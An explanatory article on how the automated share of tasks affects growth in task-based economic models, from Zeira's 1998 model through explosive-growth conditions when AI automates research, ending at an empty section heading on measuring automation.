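# How the share of tasks automated drives growth in task-based economic models

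## Zeira's 1998 model and the link from automation to growth

Task-based growth models treat production as a collection of tasks, such as threshing grain, welding a car body or booking a flight, each of which either people or machines can do. Economists use the models to work out how automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines, affects output, wages and profits. The central quantity is the automated share, β, the fraction of tasks that machines do. Much of the current literature builds on a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. A simplified version relates β to the growth rate in a short formula, but the formula fits the history of the twentieth century badly.

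### Tasks, capital and growth

The models have two inputs, labour and capital. Labour (L) is the work people do. Capital (K) is the stock of machines, software and buildings, which an economy builds up by investing part of its output. Workers and the owners of capital split the income from production, and the owners' fraction is the capital share. It averaged 34.2% in the US private business sector between 1948 and 2000, according to Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015).

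Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain. Better technology is the obvious source, but because TFP is a residual, it also includes other effects. Jones gives the example of better use of talent. In 1960, 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men, and when such professions later opened to other people, output rose with no change in the number of workers. Growth is balanced when output grows at a constant rate and the capital and labour shares of income stay constant.

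These models also depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two quantities when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ = 1, spending shares stay fixed. For example, a household that always spends a tenth of its budget on restaurant meals will eat out twice as often if the price of a meal halves. When σ is below 1, quantities respond less than prices, so whatever becomes cheaper takes up a shrinking share of spending. Computing at work is an example. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person must still decide which calculation to run.

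That decision is a weak link: an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that every task is essential in this sense when σ is below 1, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. When σ is 1 or higher, output can grow without limit even if the quantity of any one task stays fixed.

### What Zeira asked

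In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) examined the gap between rich and poor countries. He studied inventions that require less labour but more capital to make a product, and asked why only some countries adopt them.

The answer starts from a producer's cost comparison. Suppose that a machine costs $40 a day and replaces one worker. At a wage of $100 a day the producer takes the machine; at $15 the producer keeps the worker, however good the machine is. Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, writes the condition in general form. If the old method uses l units of labour and k units of capital (tools and buildings), and the machine takes m units of capital, producers switch when

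(m − k)/l ≤ w/R,

where w is the wage and R the cost of using a unit of capital. The left side is the extra capital needed per worker saved. Wages are high where productivity is high, so the machines spread there and not elsewhere.

Machines increase the output of the tasks they take over, which makes labour in the remaining tasks more valuable and raises wages. Higher wages then make it profitable to adopt more machines. A country just below the threshold does not start this process. In the working-paper version, *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth* (1995), Zeira traced large and lasting income differences between countries to small differences in their underlying conditions.

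The idea of dividing production into tasks predates Zeira's model. In *Automation and Unemployment* (2018), Nakamura and Zeira credit David Champernowne with the first task-based model. His chapter *A Dynamic Growth Model Involving A Production Function* (1961) derived an aggregate production function, which gives an economy's output from its total capital and labour, from choices between labour and machines in individual tasks. Zeira placed those choices in a complete growing economy, in which wages and the use of machines determine each other.

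### From the automated share to the growth rate

Economists who now refer to "the Zeira model" usually mean a simpler version in which automation raises the growth rate of a single economy. This version comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019). It leaves out the comparison between countries, takes β as given, and sets σ = 1.

Let there be n equally important tasks, and let X₁ to Xₙ be the amount done of each. With σ = 1, output is

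Y = A·(X₁·X₂·…·Xₙ)^(1/n),

where A is the level of TFP. One unit of labour does one unit of a manual task, and one unit of capital does one unit of an automated task. Since the tasks are alike, firms spread capital evenly over the βn automated tasks and labour evenly over the (1 − β)n others. Each automated task gets K/(βn) and each manual task gets L/((1 − β)n). Putting these amounts into the first equation, and dropping a constant that does not affect long-run growth, gives

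Y = A·K^β·L^(1−β).

This is the Cobb-Douglas function, the workhorse of growth economics, with the automated share as its exponent. (If some tasks matter more than others, β counts each task by its weight.)

In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which here is βY/K. All K units together earn βY, so the capital share equals β. This result depends on σ = 1. Jones's data on equipment provide some support for that assumption, since the relative price of equipment has fallen by more than a factor of three since 1960 while its share of GDP has held steady. But these data describe what firms and governments buy, and do not show that tasks inside production substitute for one another equally well.

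For the growth rate, suppose that the economy invests a fixed fraction s of output each year and that a fraction δ of its capital wears out. Capital then grows at the rate sY/K − δ. This rate can be constant only if Y/K is constant, so in the long run capital and output must grow at the same pace. By the production function, output per person grows at g, the growth rate of TFP, plus β times the growth rate of capital per person. If both grow at the rate G, then G = g + βG, and therefore

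G = g/(1 − β).

The factor 1/(1 − β) is a multiplier. A 1% improvement in TFP raises output by 1%. Because investment is a fixed fraction of output, the capital stock eventually rises by 1%, which adds another β% to output. The extra output leads to more investment, which adds β²%, and the series 1 + β + β² + … sums to 1/(1 − β). Labour cannot accumulate as capital does, so when more tasks depend on labour, the terms shrink faster and the multiplier is smaller.

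The investment rate s does not appear in the formula, so an economy that invests more of its output is richer but does not grow faster in the long run. If g is zero, long-run growth is zero at every β below 1, because automation in this model amplifies growth that comes from another source.

Jones's accounting for the United States, in which TFP contributed 2.0 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour between 1948 and 2013, gives a reasonable value for g. That figure includes the capital accumulation that TFP growth causes, so with a capital share of one third, the underlying g is two thirds of 2.0%, or 1.33% a year.

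| Automated share β | Multiplier 1/(1 − β) | Long-run growth per person | Years for income to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.0% | 35 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.7% | 26 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 4.0% | 17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13% | 5 |

The growth rate is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. Halving that share from two thirds to one third doubles growth, and so does halving it from 20% to 10%, although the second step automates far fewer tasks. This is why growth rises so steeply in the last rows of the table.

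They are also a long way off, even within the model, because the machines have to accumulate first. With a constant population and 5% of capital wearing out each year, the ratio of capital to output moves halfway to its long-run value in about 15 years when β is one third and about 38 years when β is 0.9.

Aghion and colleagues note that automating a task raises output only if K/β exceeds L/(1 − β), meaning that each automated task has more capital than each manual task has labour. In the σ = 1 version, this is the same as requiring that a worker cost more than the unit of capital that would replace them. The simplified model therefore still implicitly contains Zeira's original adoption condition.

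At β = 1 the formula fails because it divides by zero. Production no longer uses labour, output is Y = A·K, and the capital share is 100%. Output now grows at g + sA − δ, which rises with A. Suppose the economy invests 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital initially yields a third of a unit of output, about the ratio in Jones's data for the United States. Growth then starts at 3%. After 52 years A has doubled and growth is 9.7%; after another 52 it is 23%. Growth accelerates without limit, but output is finite at every date.

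Rising TFP causes the acceleration, which full automation alone would not produce. In Zeira's 2006 model, by contrast, TFP stays fixed at a level a while machines spread to more tasks. As the automated share approaches 1, a unit of capital yields a/b units of output, where b is the average cost of a machine (a geometric mean over tasks). Growth then settles at a constant rate, a/(b(1 + ρ)) − 1, where ρ is the rate at which households discount the future. If a is no greater than b(1 + ρ), growth eventually stops.

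### The conflict with Kaldor's facts

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a list of "stylized facts" that any theory of growth should reproduce. According to *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019), he held that output per worker grows at a steady rate, that capital per worker keeps rising, and that the profit rate, the ratio of capital to output and the division of income between capital and labour show no long-run trend. Kaldor's paper contained no systematic data, but Herrendorf and colleagues checked the list against post-war figures for the United States and Britain and found it a reasonable first approximation, with some exceptions.

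An economy satisfies every item if β is constant, but not if β rises. β is unlikely to have stayed constant over the long run of industrialisation, as combine harvesters replaced threshers and software took over much of the work of typists and travel agents. If such changes had raised β from one third to one half, the formula would give growth of 2.7% and a capital share of 50%. But according to Jones's figures, US income per person grew by 2.06% a year in the first half of the twentieth century and by 2.16% a year from 1950 to 2007. The capital share was about a third in the post-war decades.

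The capital share has since risen, reaching 38.7% by 2012 in Jones's series. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, reports a record low for labour on its quarterly measure, which is not directly comparable with Jones's series. The simplified model implies that advancing automation lowers the labour share and raises growth, but Herrendorf and colleagues find that growth in output per worker has slowed since the 1970s. With g at 1.33%, a rise in β from 34.2% to 38.7% would lift long-run growth only from about 2.0% to 2.2%, and a modest slowdown in TFP could easily hide that. The longer stretch of stability before 2000 is a more serious difficulty for the model.

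Zeira himself, writing with Nakamura, acknowledges two shortcomings of the 1998 model. It implies no TFP growth, and it implies that labour's share of income eventually falls to zero. Aghion and colleagues remove the first by letting A grow at the rate g. The second remains as long as the automated share β keeps rising towards 1, with σ = 1 and a fixed list of tasks. Later models avoid it by dropping one of those last two assumptions. They either add new tasks for people or make tasks complements, with σ below 1.

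## Reconciling automation with steady growth, 2016 to 2024

### New tasks for people

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, 2018; first circulated in 2016) keeps Zeira's automation but lets the list of tasks change. Firms automate old tasks while researchers invent new ones, which people do at first. For example, computer repair and spreadsheet data entry did not exist a century ago.

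Newer tasks have higher numbers. At any date, production uses the tasks numbered from N − 1 to N. Machines can do the tasks numbered up to I, and only people can do those from I to N. Automation raises I. Inventing a task raises N, and N − 1 rises with it, so the oldest task drops out. A worker's output in task i is proportional to e^(Ai), where A measures how steeply workers' productivity rises from older tasks to newer ones, not the level of TFP. A machine is equally productive in every task.

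If firms use machines wherever they can, the automated share β is I − (N − 1). Suppose that I and N both rise by Δ a year. β then stays constant, because machines gain tasks at I as fast as they lose them at the old end of the range. People meanwhile move up to newer tasks, where their productivity is higher by a factor of e^(AΔ). The effect is the same as if every worker improved at the rate AΔ in an unchanged set of tasks. Capital accumulates at the same pace, the income shares are constant, and output per person grows at

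growth = AΔ.

For example, suppose 2% of tasks turn over each year (Δ = 0.02) and A = 1, so that a worker is 2.7 times as productive in the newest task as in the oldest. Growth is then 2% a year.

β does not appear in this formula. An economy that has automated 70% of its tasks grows no faster than one that has automated 30%, although its output may be higher. In the simplified Zeira model, where growth is g/(1 − β), technical progress raises the output of machines and people alike, and more machines mean a larger multiplier. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model progress comes only through the productivity of people.

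Even where machines can do a task, firms use them only if they cost less than labor. The long-run cost of capital depends on how patient households are, since more patient households will save for a lower return. Acemoglu and Restrepo's Proposition 4 takes the paths of N and I as given and distinguishes four kinds of long-run balanced growth.

| Case | When it arises | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
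| Full automation | Capital is very cheap and I has caught up with N | Machines do every task, labour earns nothing, and growth comes from accumulating capital |
| Immediate automation | Firms adopt each machine as soon as it is available, and I and N advance together | β is constant and growth is AΔ |
| Eventual automation | Machines are available before they are profitable, so firms wait for wages to rise | β is constant at a level that costs determine, and growth is AΔ |
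| No automation | Capital is too expensive to replace people in any task | β is zero and growth is AΔ |

Immediate automation requires I and N to advance at the same pace, which Proposition 4 only assumes. In the full model, research can go into automating tasks or inventing new ones, depending on which is more profitable. If automation pulls ahead, productivity rises by more than wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to output. Replacing another worker then saves less money, while a new task that uses labour becomes more profitable, so research shifts towards new tasks and N catches up.

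This correction fails if capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, because the economy then automates every task. In a plain-language brief with the same title, Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn that new tasks will not necessarily be created as fast as existing ones are automated, and that growth may harm labour if they are not. In their model, with capital fixed, automation lowers employment and the labour share, and it can even lower wages.

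As evidence that new tasks matter, Acemoglu and Restrepo show that employment later grew faster in US occupations with more new job titles. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a study by David Autor and colleagues found that at least 18% of US workers are in new kinds of work, and that people who move into such work earn more because the expertise it needs is scarce. The MIT Stone Center's article of the same title adds that building factories during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers into more expert jobs. Public spending can therefore also create new tasks, even before labour becomes cheap. But none of this evidence compares how fast new tasks appear with how fast existing ones are automated, and the model's balance depends on those relative rates.

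Jones and Tonetti raise a more basic difficulty, which is that adding a task can reduce output when σ is below 1 and every task is essential. In their illustrative formula with σ = 0.5, output is the reciprocal of the sum of the tasks' reciprocals. If people divide 100 hours equally between two tasks and do one unit an hour, output is 1/(1/50 + 1/50) = 25. Splitting the same 100 hours equally among three essential tasks lowers output to about 11. New tasks are clearly beneficial only when tasks are substitutes, as with σ = 2, where the same change would raise output from 200 to 300.

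This objection does not apply to Acemoglu and Restrepo's equations, because each new task replaces an old one and the total stays constant. But machines do the oldest tasks, so every replacement returns some production from machines to people. Jones and Tonetti assume that this never happens. In their model the list of tasks is fixed, and inventions are new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. If they are right, β can only rise, and something other than new tasks must explain why growth and the capital share were so stable.

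### Tasks as complements

Aghion and colleagues explain how growth can stay steady as automation spreads. They keep the list of tasks fixed, let the automated share, β, rise towards 1, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, below 1.

The case σ = 0.5 shows how this works with little algebra. Leave out all technical progress except automation. Reciprocals again determine output, but with a fixed list the model averages them over tasks instead of adding them up, so 1/Y is the average of 1/X, where X is the amount done of a task. As before, each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each human task L/(1 − β) units of labour. A fraction β of the tasks therefore contributes β·(β/K) to the average, and the rest contribute (1 − β)·((1 − β)/L). Hence

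1/Y = β²/K + (1 − β)²/L.

Automation thus has the same effect as multiplying the labour force by 1/(1 − β)² and the capital stock by 1/β². When β rises from 50% to 75%, the labour multiplier rises from 4 to 16, while the capital multiplier falls from 4 to 1.8. Aghion and colleagues call this result surprising, since one might expect automation to make capital more effective. It occurs because people work on half as many tasks and do twice as much of each, while the same machines must cover more tasks. Output still rises as long as K/β exceeds L/(1 − β). With σ above 1, both effects reverse.

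For other values of σ below 1, the labour multiplier is (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)). Suppose that firms automate a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. Then 1 − β shrinks at the rate x, and the labour multiplier grows at the rate x/(1 − σ). The capital multiplier meanwhile approaches 1 and stops changing. In the long run the economy behaves as if its workers were improving steadily, and with a constant population

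growth tends to x/(1 − σ).

With x = 1% and σ = 0.5, growth approaches 2% a year. If automation starts from zero, the economy invests 21% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year, the equation for Y gives the following path.

| Years since automation began | Automated share β | Capital share | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 86% | 25% | 1.9% |
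| Limit | 100% | 33% | 2.0% |

β more than doubles between the first row and the third, yet growth hardly moves. Nor does the capital share equal β, as it does when σ = 1. After 100 years people do 37% of the tasks and earn 87% of the income.

The economist William Baumol described the cause in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises fast, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. With σ below 1, spending shifts away from whatever becomes cheaper. In the model, automating a task makes it much cheaper, and after 100 years a task that people do receives about eleven times as much spending as an automated one. Aghion and colleagues sum up the idea by saying that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

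The same effect keeps the capital share below 100%. For σ = 0.5, the ratio of the capital share to the labour share is

(β/(1 − β))² × L/K.

Automation raises the first factor. Capital accumulation lowers the second, because a larger supply of machines makes automated tasks cheaper relative to human ones. Late in the process, the first factor grows by about 2% a year and the second shrinks by 2% a year, so the ratio levels off. The limit depends on investment. With σ = 0.5, the capital share tends to the sum of the growth and depreciation rates, divided by the investment rate, which here is 7%/21%, or one third.

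The model's growth becomes balanced only in the limit. The capital share climbs from zero to 25% during the first two centuries, so the model matches Kaldor's facts only once the economy has automated nearly all tasks.

It also requires automation to be the only source of progress. If TFP grows at the rate g as well, growth tends to g + x/(1 − σ), which is still steady. But the capital share drifts towards zero, because machines keep getting more productive and their output keeps getting cheaper. Automation can offset this only by proceeding faster. Aghion and colleagues work out the path of β that holds the capital share exactly constant, and find that on this path

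growth of output = g + β × growth of capital.

Growth rises with β. While growth accelerates, capital grows more slowly than output, which keeps growth below g/(1 − β). That ceiling rises quickly with β. With g = 2%, the rate in the paper's simulation, it is 4% when β is one half and 8% when β is three quarters. A constant capital share therefore does not guarantee steady growth.

In another simulation, Aghion and colleagues alternate thirty years of automation with thirty years of none, while TFP grows at 0.4% a year. At one point the economy has a high capital share and slow growth, much like the recent United States. They add that other parameter values give a wide range of outcomes, so the resemblance shows only that the model can produce such a period.

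Balanced growth also fails if automation is too fast for investment to keep up. Aghion and colleagues report this result in a footnote and credit it to Restrepo. In the example above, a machine produces at most one unit of output a year in these units, so capital can grow by at most 16% a year, the 21% of output that is invested minus the 5% of capital that wears out. If x is above 8%, x/(1 − σ) exceeds 16%. The human tasks then no longer limit output, since each receives more than enough labour, and machines become the scarce input. The capital share tends to 100%, and growth tends to 16% however fast automation proceeds.

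### Better machines on automated tasks

Aghion and colleagues also noted that if technical progress improves only machines, it could lower the capital share at exactly the rate at which automation raises it. They thought such a coincidence unlikely at first sight and left the question to others. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu built a model around this balance in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024).

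Progress in their model takes two forms. Machines take over more tasks, which raises β, and they get better at the tasks they already do, which raises an index Z of machine productivity. People never become more productive at any given task. With σ below 1, the Baumol effect applies to each machine separately: the better it gets, the smaller its task's share of GDP. The index is scaled so that

capital share = β/Z.

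When σ = 0.5, for example, a machine that becomes four times as productive doubles its index and halves its task's share of GDP. A 2022 draft of the paper describes the two forms of progress as a "tug of war", in which new uses for computers raise the capital share and faster computers lower it.

Growth is balanced if β and Z rise at the same rate while 1 − β shrinks at a constant rate x. Output per person then grows at x/(1 − σ), the same rate as in Aghion and colleagues' model, but the economy does not have to approach full automation first. With x = 1% and σ = 0.5, as before, and a capital share of one third, Z must be 1.2 when β is 39%, 1.9 when β is 63%, and 2.6 when β is 86%. If machines improve at this pace, growth is 2% and the capital share is one third at all three dates.

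In this example, Z never has to exceed 3, so average machine productivity approaches a ceiling while income per person grows forever. Jones and Liu show that if firms automate the easiest tasks first, the average levels off even though individual machines can improve without limit. Each newly automated task starts with a less productive machine than earlier ones did, which holds the average down. Firms still adopt these machines because wages have risen by then.

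The required schedule could be as much of a coincidence as the one Aghion and colleagues doubted. Jones and Liu extend the model so that firms choose how much to invest in each form of progress, and those choices lead to balanced growth. This makes balance more plausible but does not show that it happened this way. Acemoglu and Restrepo obtain equally steady growth by assuming the opposite, that people move into tasks at which they are more productive while machines never improve. Kaldor's facts are consistent with both models, even though β rises towards 1 in Jones and Liu's and stays constant in Acemoglu and Restrepo's.

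In the draft, Jones and Liu fit the model to US data from 1947 to 2019, finding the values of β and Z that reproduce output per hour and the labour share in each year. Automation and machine productivity rose broadly in parallel from the late 1940s to the early 1990s. Between 2000 and 2010 automation surged while the index of machine productivity fell, which suggests that firms were adopting machines barely cheaper than the workers they replaced. After 2010 both rose in parallel again, but more slowly. Because the model has two unknowns to match two series, it will fit almost any history, so these results interpret the data rather than test the model.

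Workers fare badly when new machines are weak. Jones and Liu consider an extreme case in which every new machine is only just worth adopting and existing machines never improve. Income per person then grows at the rate x, but wages do not grow, so the owners of capital receive the whole gain. With x = 1% and an initial labour share of two thirds, income per person is 65% higher after 50 years and the labour share has fallen to 40%.

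*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another way the balance can fail. In this model, machines improve by accumulating data, and tasks with more data can attract more capital, which produces still more data. The results depend on η, which measures how quickly additional data lose their value. If σ is below 1/η, automation eventually reaches every task and spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, so the capital share rises. In the paper's numerical example, η is 0.2, so the threshold for σ is 5. The capital share can therefore rise with automation even when tasks are strong complements.

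## When automating research makes growth explode, 2019 to 2026

### Research as a set of tasks

In the models so far, automation affects the production of goods, and any other technical progress is taken as given. But research also consists of tasks, such as analysing data, sequencing genomes or running experiments, and machines can take these over too. Aghion and colleagues therefore also apply the task model to the production of ideas.

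Let A now stand for the stock of ideas, and let people make all goods, so that output is Y = A·L. Research effort R combines the output of all research tasks, and the economy gains R·A^φ new ideas a year. The stock of ideas then grows at the rate

growth of ideas = R/A^(1−φ).

The exponent φ measures the returns to past ideas. When φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so researchers need (1 − φ)% more effort to keep growth constant after each 1% rise in A.

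If σ is below 1, the tasks people still do eventually limit research, because machines accumulate faster than researchers do. As in goods production, automation then has the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by (1 − β_R)^(−1/(1−σ)), where β_R is the automated share of research tasks. If σ and φ are both 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, long-run growth is 2%. If β_R then jumps permanently from 50% to 75%, the effective number of researchers quadruples. Growth also jumps, but it falls back to 2% as ideas get harder to find. Income per person ends up 16 times as high as it would have been without the jump. If φ is instead −2.1, which is close to estimates for the US economy, it ends up only 1.6 times as high.

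Continuing automation raises the growth rate itself. If firms automate a fraction x of the remaining research tasks each year, and the number of researchers grows at the rate n, long-run growth is

(n + x/(1 − σ))/(1 − φ).

With x = 1%, growth in the example rises from 2% to 6% a year and stays there, provided machines accumulate faster than the effective research force grows, which a φ above 0 ensures. With σ above 1, growth would explode under fairly general conditions even without further automation, because capital could replace researchers altogether. Aghion and colleagues see this as one reason to focus on values of σ below 1.

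### When every research task is automated

Fully automating goods production can make growth accelerate, but not explode. Fully automating research can have a more extreme effect, even if people still make all the goods, because research effort then depends on capital, capital grows with output, and output grows with ideas. In a simplified version where capital is proportional to ideas, growth is proportional to A^φ.

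If φ is above 0, every addition to the stock of ideas raises the growth rate, and output becomes infinite after 1/(φ × initial growth rate) years. With φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, that takes 100 years. Growth reaches 4% after 50 years, 8% after 75 and 20% after 90. If φ is 0, growth is steady, and if φ is negative, growth slows toward zero even with full automation.

Evidence for the economy as a whole suggests that φ is negative. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025), a survey, cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that implies φ is about −2. On that estimate, automating research alone would raise long-run growth per person only from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it. Growth could still be rapid for a while. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the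 Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

### Explosive growth with partial automation

When σ = 1, growth can explode while people still do some tasks in both goods production and research. Let output be Y = A^η·K^β·L^(1−β), where η is the percentage by which 1% more ideas raises output directly. The same functional form for research gives

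new ideas per year = K^(β_R) × A^φ × a constant,

where the constant reflects a fixed number of researchers.

The condition for an explosion follows from tracing the effect of 1% more ideas. Output rises by η%, and investment then raises capital and output further, through the same multiplier as in the simplified Zeira model. In the long run, capital is η/(1 − β)% higher. Each extra 1% of capital adds β_R% to research effort, which supports a stock of ideas β_R/(1 − φ)% larger. Multiplying these two effects gives the strength of the whole loop,

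[η/(1 − β)] × [β_R/(1 − φ)].

If the product exceeds 1, each round adds more ideas than the one before, and growth explodes. Rearranged, the condition is

η·β_R > (1 − β)(1 − φ).

With η = 1, it gives the following minimum automated shares of research.

| Automated share of goods production, β | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 33% | 67% | Impossible |
| 1/2 | 25% | 50% | Impossible |
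| 0.8 | 10% | 20% | 62% |

Automation in one sector can partly make up for a lack of it in the other. But when ideas get harder to find as fast as in the last column, fully automating research makes growth explode only once machines also do about 68% of goods production.

Aghion and colleagues' 2019 proof contained an error. Philip Trammell found it and supplied a correct proof, so the condition stands. Charles Jones suspected that a simpler proof existed, and in December 2025 he obtained one from the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, as he explains in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026). In this proof, the stocks of capital and ideas are measured as K^(1−β) and A^(1−φ), units in which neither stock's own size slows its growth. Each then grows in proportion to a power of the other, and the product of the two powers is the strength of the feedback loop between them. When that product exceeds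 1, the stock of ideas reaches infinity at a finite date. Depreciation cannot prevent this, because it removes only a fixed percentage of capital while the loop adds an ever larger percentage.

According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the result also depends on models in which a shortage of researchers is the main limit on growth. Trammell and Korinek describe other possible limits. If experiments have to be done in sequence, more researchers add little beyond some point. Rapid innovation may also discourage investment, because each inventor's product becomes obsolete too soon to pay for itself.

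### Limits to an explosion

Aghion and colleagues raise several objections themselves, including that good ideas may run out. AI could help with part of this problem, since human researchers must master ever more knowledge before they can add to it, and a machine may be able to absorb far more. But if discoveries themselves are becoming scarcer, a better researcher does not change what there is to discover.

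Some essential tasks may improve slowly even after machines take them over. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room to improve. With σ below 1, growth would depend more on the power plants than on the computers. An AI that rapidly improved itself at cognitive tasks would therefore not necessarily make output explode. It would also have to speed up physical tasks, and the laws of physics may limit how much those can improve.

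### Software and chip research

The estimate that φ is about −2 is an average for the whole economy, and the technologies behind AI have improved much faster for a given research effort. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research on AI software, computer hardware and everything else as separate sectors.

AI workers in this model are a form of capital. Their effective number depends on how many chips the economy buys, how good those chips are and how efficiently software uses them. Call the shares of tasks that AI takes over β_S in software research, β_H in hardware research, β_G in general research and β_Y in goods production. These count only tasks that people do at the start. Let d be the percentage by which research effort must rise for each 1% improvement in a technology, so that d equals 1 − φ, and let ℓ be labour's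 initial share of income. In the simplest case, growth explodes if

β_S/d_S + β_H/d_H + β_G/(ℓ·d_G) + β_Y > 1.

Each term gives the percentage by which 1% more AI workers eventually increases the number of AI workers through one channel:

- **Software research, β_S/d_S.** More AI workers improve the software, which lets the same chips do more work.
- **Hardware research, β_H/d_H.** They also design better chips, so each dollar buys more computing power.
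- **General research, β_G/(ℓ·d_G).** Progress elsewhere raises output, part of which pays for more chips. Dividing by ℓ accounts for the further investment that higher output makes possible.
- **Goods production, β_Y.** AI workers add to output directly, which also pays for more chips.

Davidson and colleagues use a d of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. These values imply that each 1% increase in research effort has improved chips by about 5% and technology in general by 0.3%. With a labour share of two thirds, the formula gives these thresholds.

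| Where AI takes over the same share β of tasks | Left side of the condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 7.5β | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6β | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5β | 20% |
| Software research only | β | About 100% |

In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate. They warn that an economy just above the threshold for an explosion might take many decades to reach infinite output.

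Most of the 7.5 comes from the two AI technologies, software and hardware. Without their terms, the left side falls to 1.5β, and the threshold rises from 13% to about two thirds. The remaining condition is the one from Aghion and colleagues, with η = 1 and φ = −2.1.

The result therefore depends heavily on the hardware estimate, which may be too favourable. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate assumes chip research did not benefit from advances in other industries. If the true value of d were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold for all sectors would be 20%.

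Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. With parameters that follow recent trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years. In the formula, software alone brings the left side to exactly 1, and the other sectors raise it to 1.32. If the estimate of d for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the left side would be 0.99 and growth would not explode. The simulation also sets σ = 1, so the tasks that people still do never hold back the rest.

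### Bottlenecks in research

That last assumption is the most doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much faster research advances when AI improves, given a fixed research budget and research tasks that are complements.

His main examples use σ = 0.5 and assume, based on US and OECD data, that machines account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, research would advance only 2.25 times as fast. If AI made machines infinitely productive at only half of those tasks, while microscopes and particle accelerators stayed as they are, research would advance 1.44 times as fast. By the same formula, infinitely productive AI on tasks that account for 13% of research spending would speed up research by 32%.

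AI speeds up research much more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at the ones it already does. If machines were infinitely productive, automating a quarter of the tasks that people now do would make research 4 times as fast, and automating 90% would make it 225 times as fast. To make research 10 times as fast, AI must take over about half of human research tasks, however capable it is. If it takes over 80%, machines need to be only about 10 times as productive as today for the same speedup. These are initial effects, and they shrink over time if ideas get harder to find.

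The evidence for σ = 0.5 is suggestive. Benjamin Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found a typical value of about 0.5 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But that work measured how well people substitute for one another in teams, and machines may differ. Jones also observes that his computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. Bottlenecks are probably stronger in some fields than in others. He expects that a highly capable AI could speed up progress enormously in mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, while drug development would still depend on experiments. AI software therefore has more room for fast progress than most of the economy, although faster research in one field does not remove bottlenecks elsewhere.

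Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important. As the number of AI workers grows, each further 1% increase adds less to output, and growth slows. But they argue that automation can offset this if it keeps reaching new tasks fast enough.

How fast that is depends on σ. With σ below 1, the thresholds above apply to the percentage by which 1% more AI workers raises output, not to the share of tasks automated. In a competitive market, this percentage equals AI's share of spending. Aghion and colleagues' equation for a constant capital share implies that AI's share of spending holds steady only if the ratio of automated to human tasks, β/(1 − β), grows (1 − σ) times as fast as the number of AI workers per person.

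Suppose that σ = 0.5 and the number of AI workers doubles every seven months. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown at that pace since 2022. The ratio of automated to unautomated tasks must then double every 14 months. Starting from 13%, the automated share has to reach 23% after 14 months, 37% after 28 and 54% after 42. Better software would add to the number of AI workers, so the automated share would have to rise even faster.

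An explosion requires even more automation. The number of AI workers becomes infinite at a finite date, so the share of tasks left to people must fall to zero by that date. The fraction of remaining tasks automated each year therefore has to keep rising, because a constant fraction would always leave some tasks to people. Jones and Tonetti also automate research in their model, but they find that growth accelerates very slowly when there are weak links.

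The automation of AI research is advancing quickly but unevenly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI already does a major part of the work, mainly coding. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a July 2026 study in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In October 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch noted that, according to Google's documentation, the Gemini 4 Argon model had not reached Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

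## Measuring the automated share and projecting it forward, 2024 to 2026

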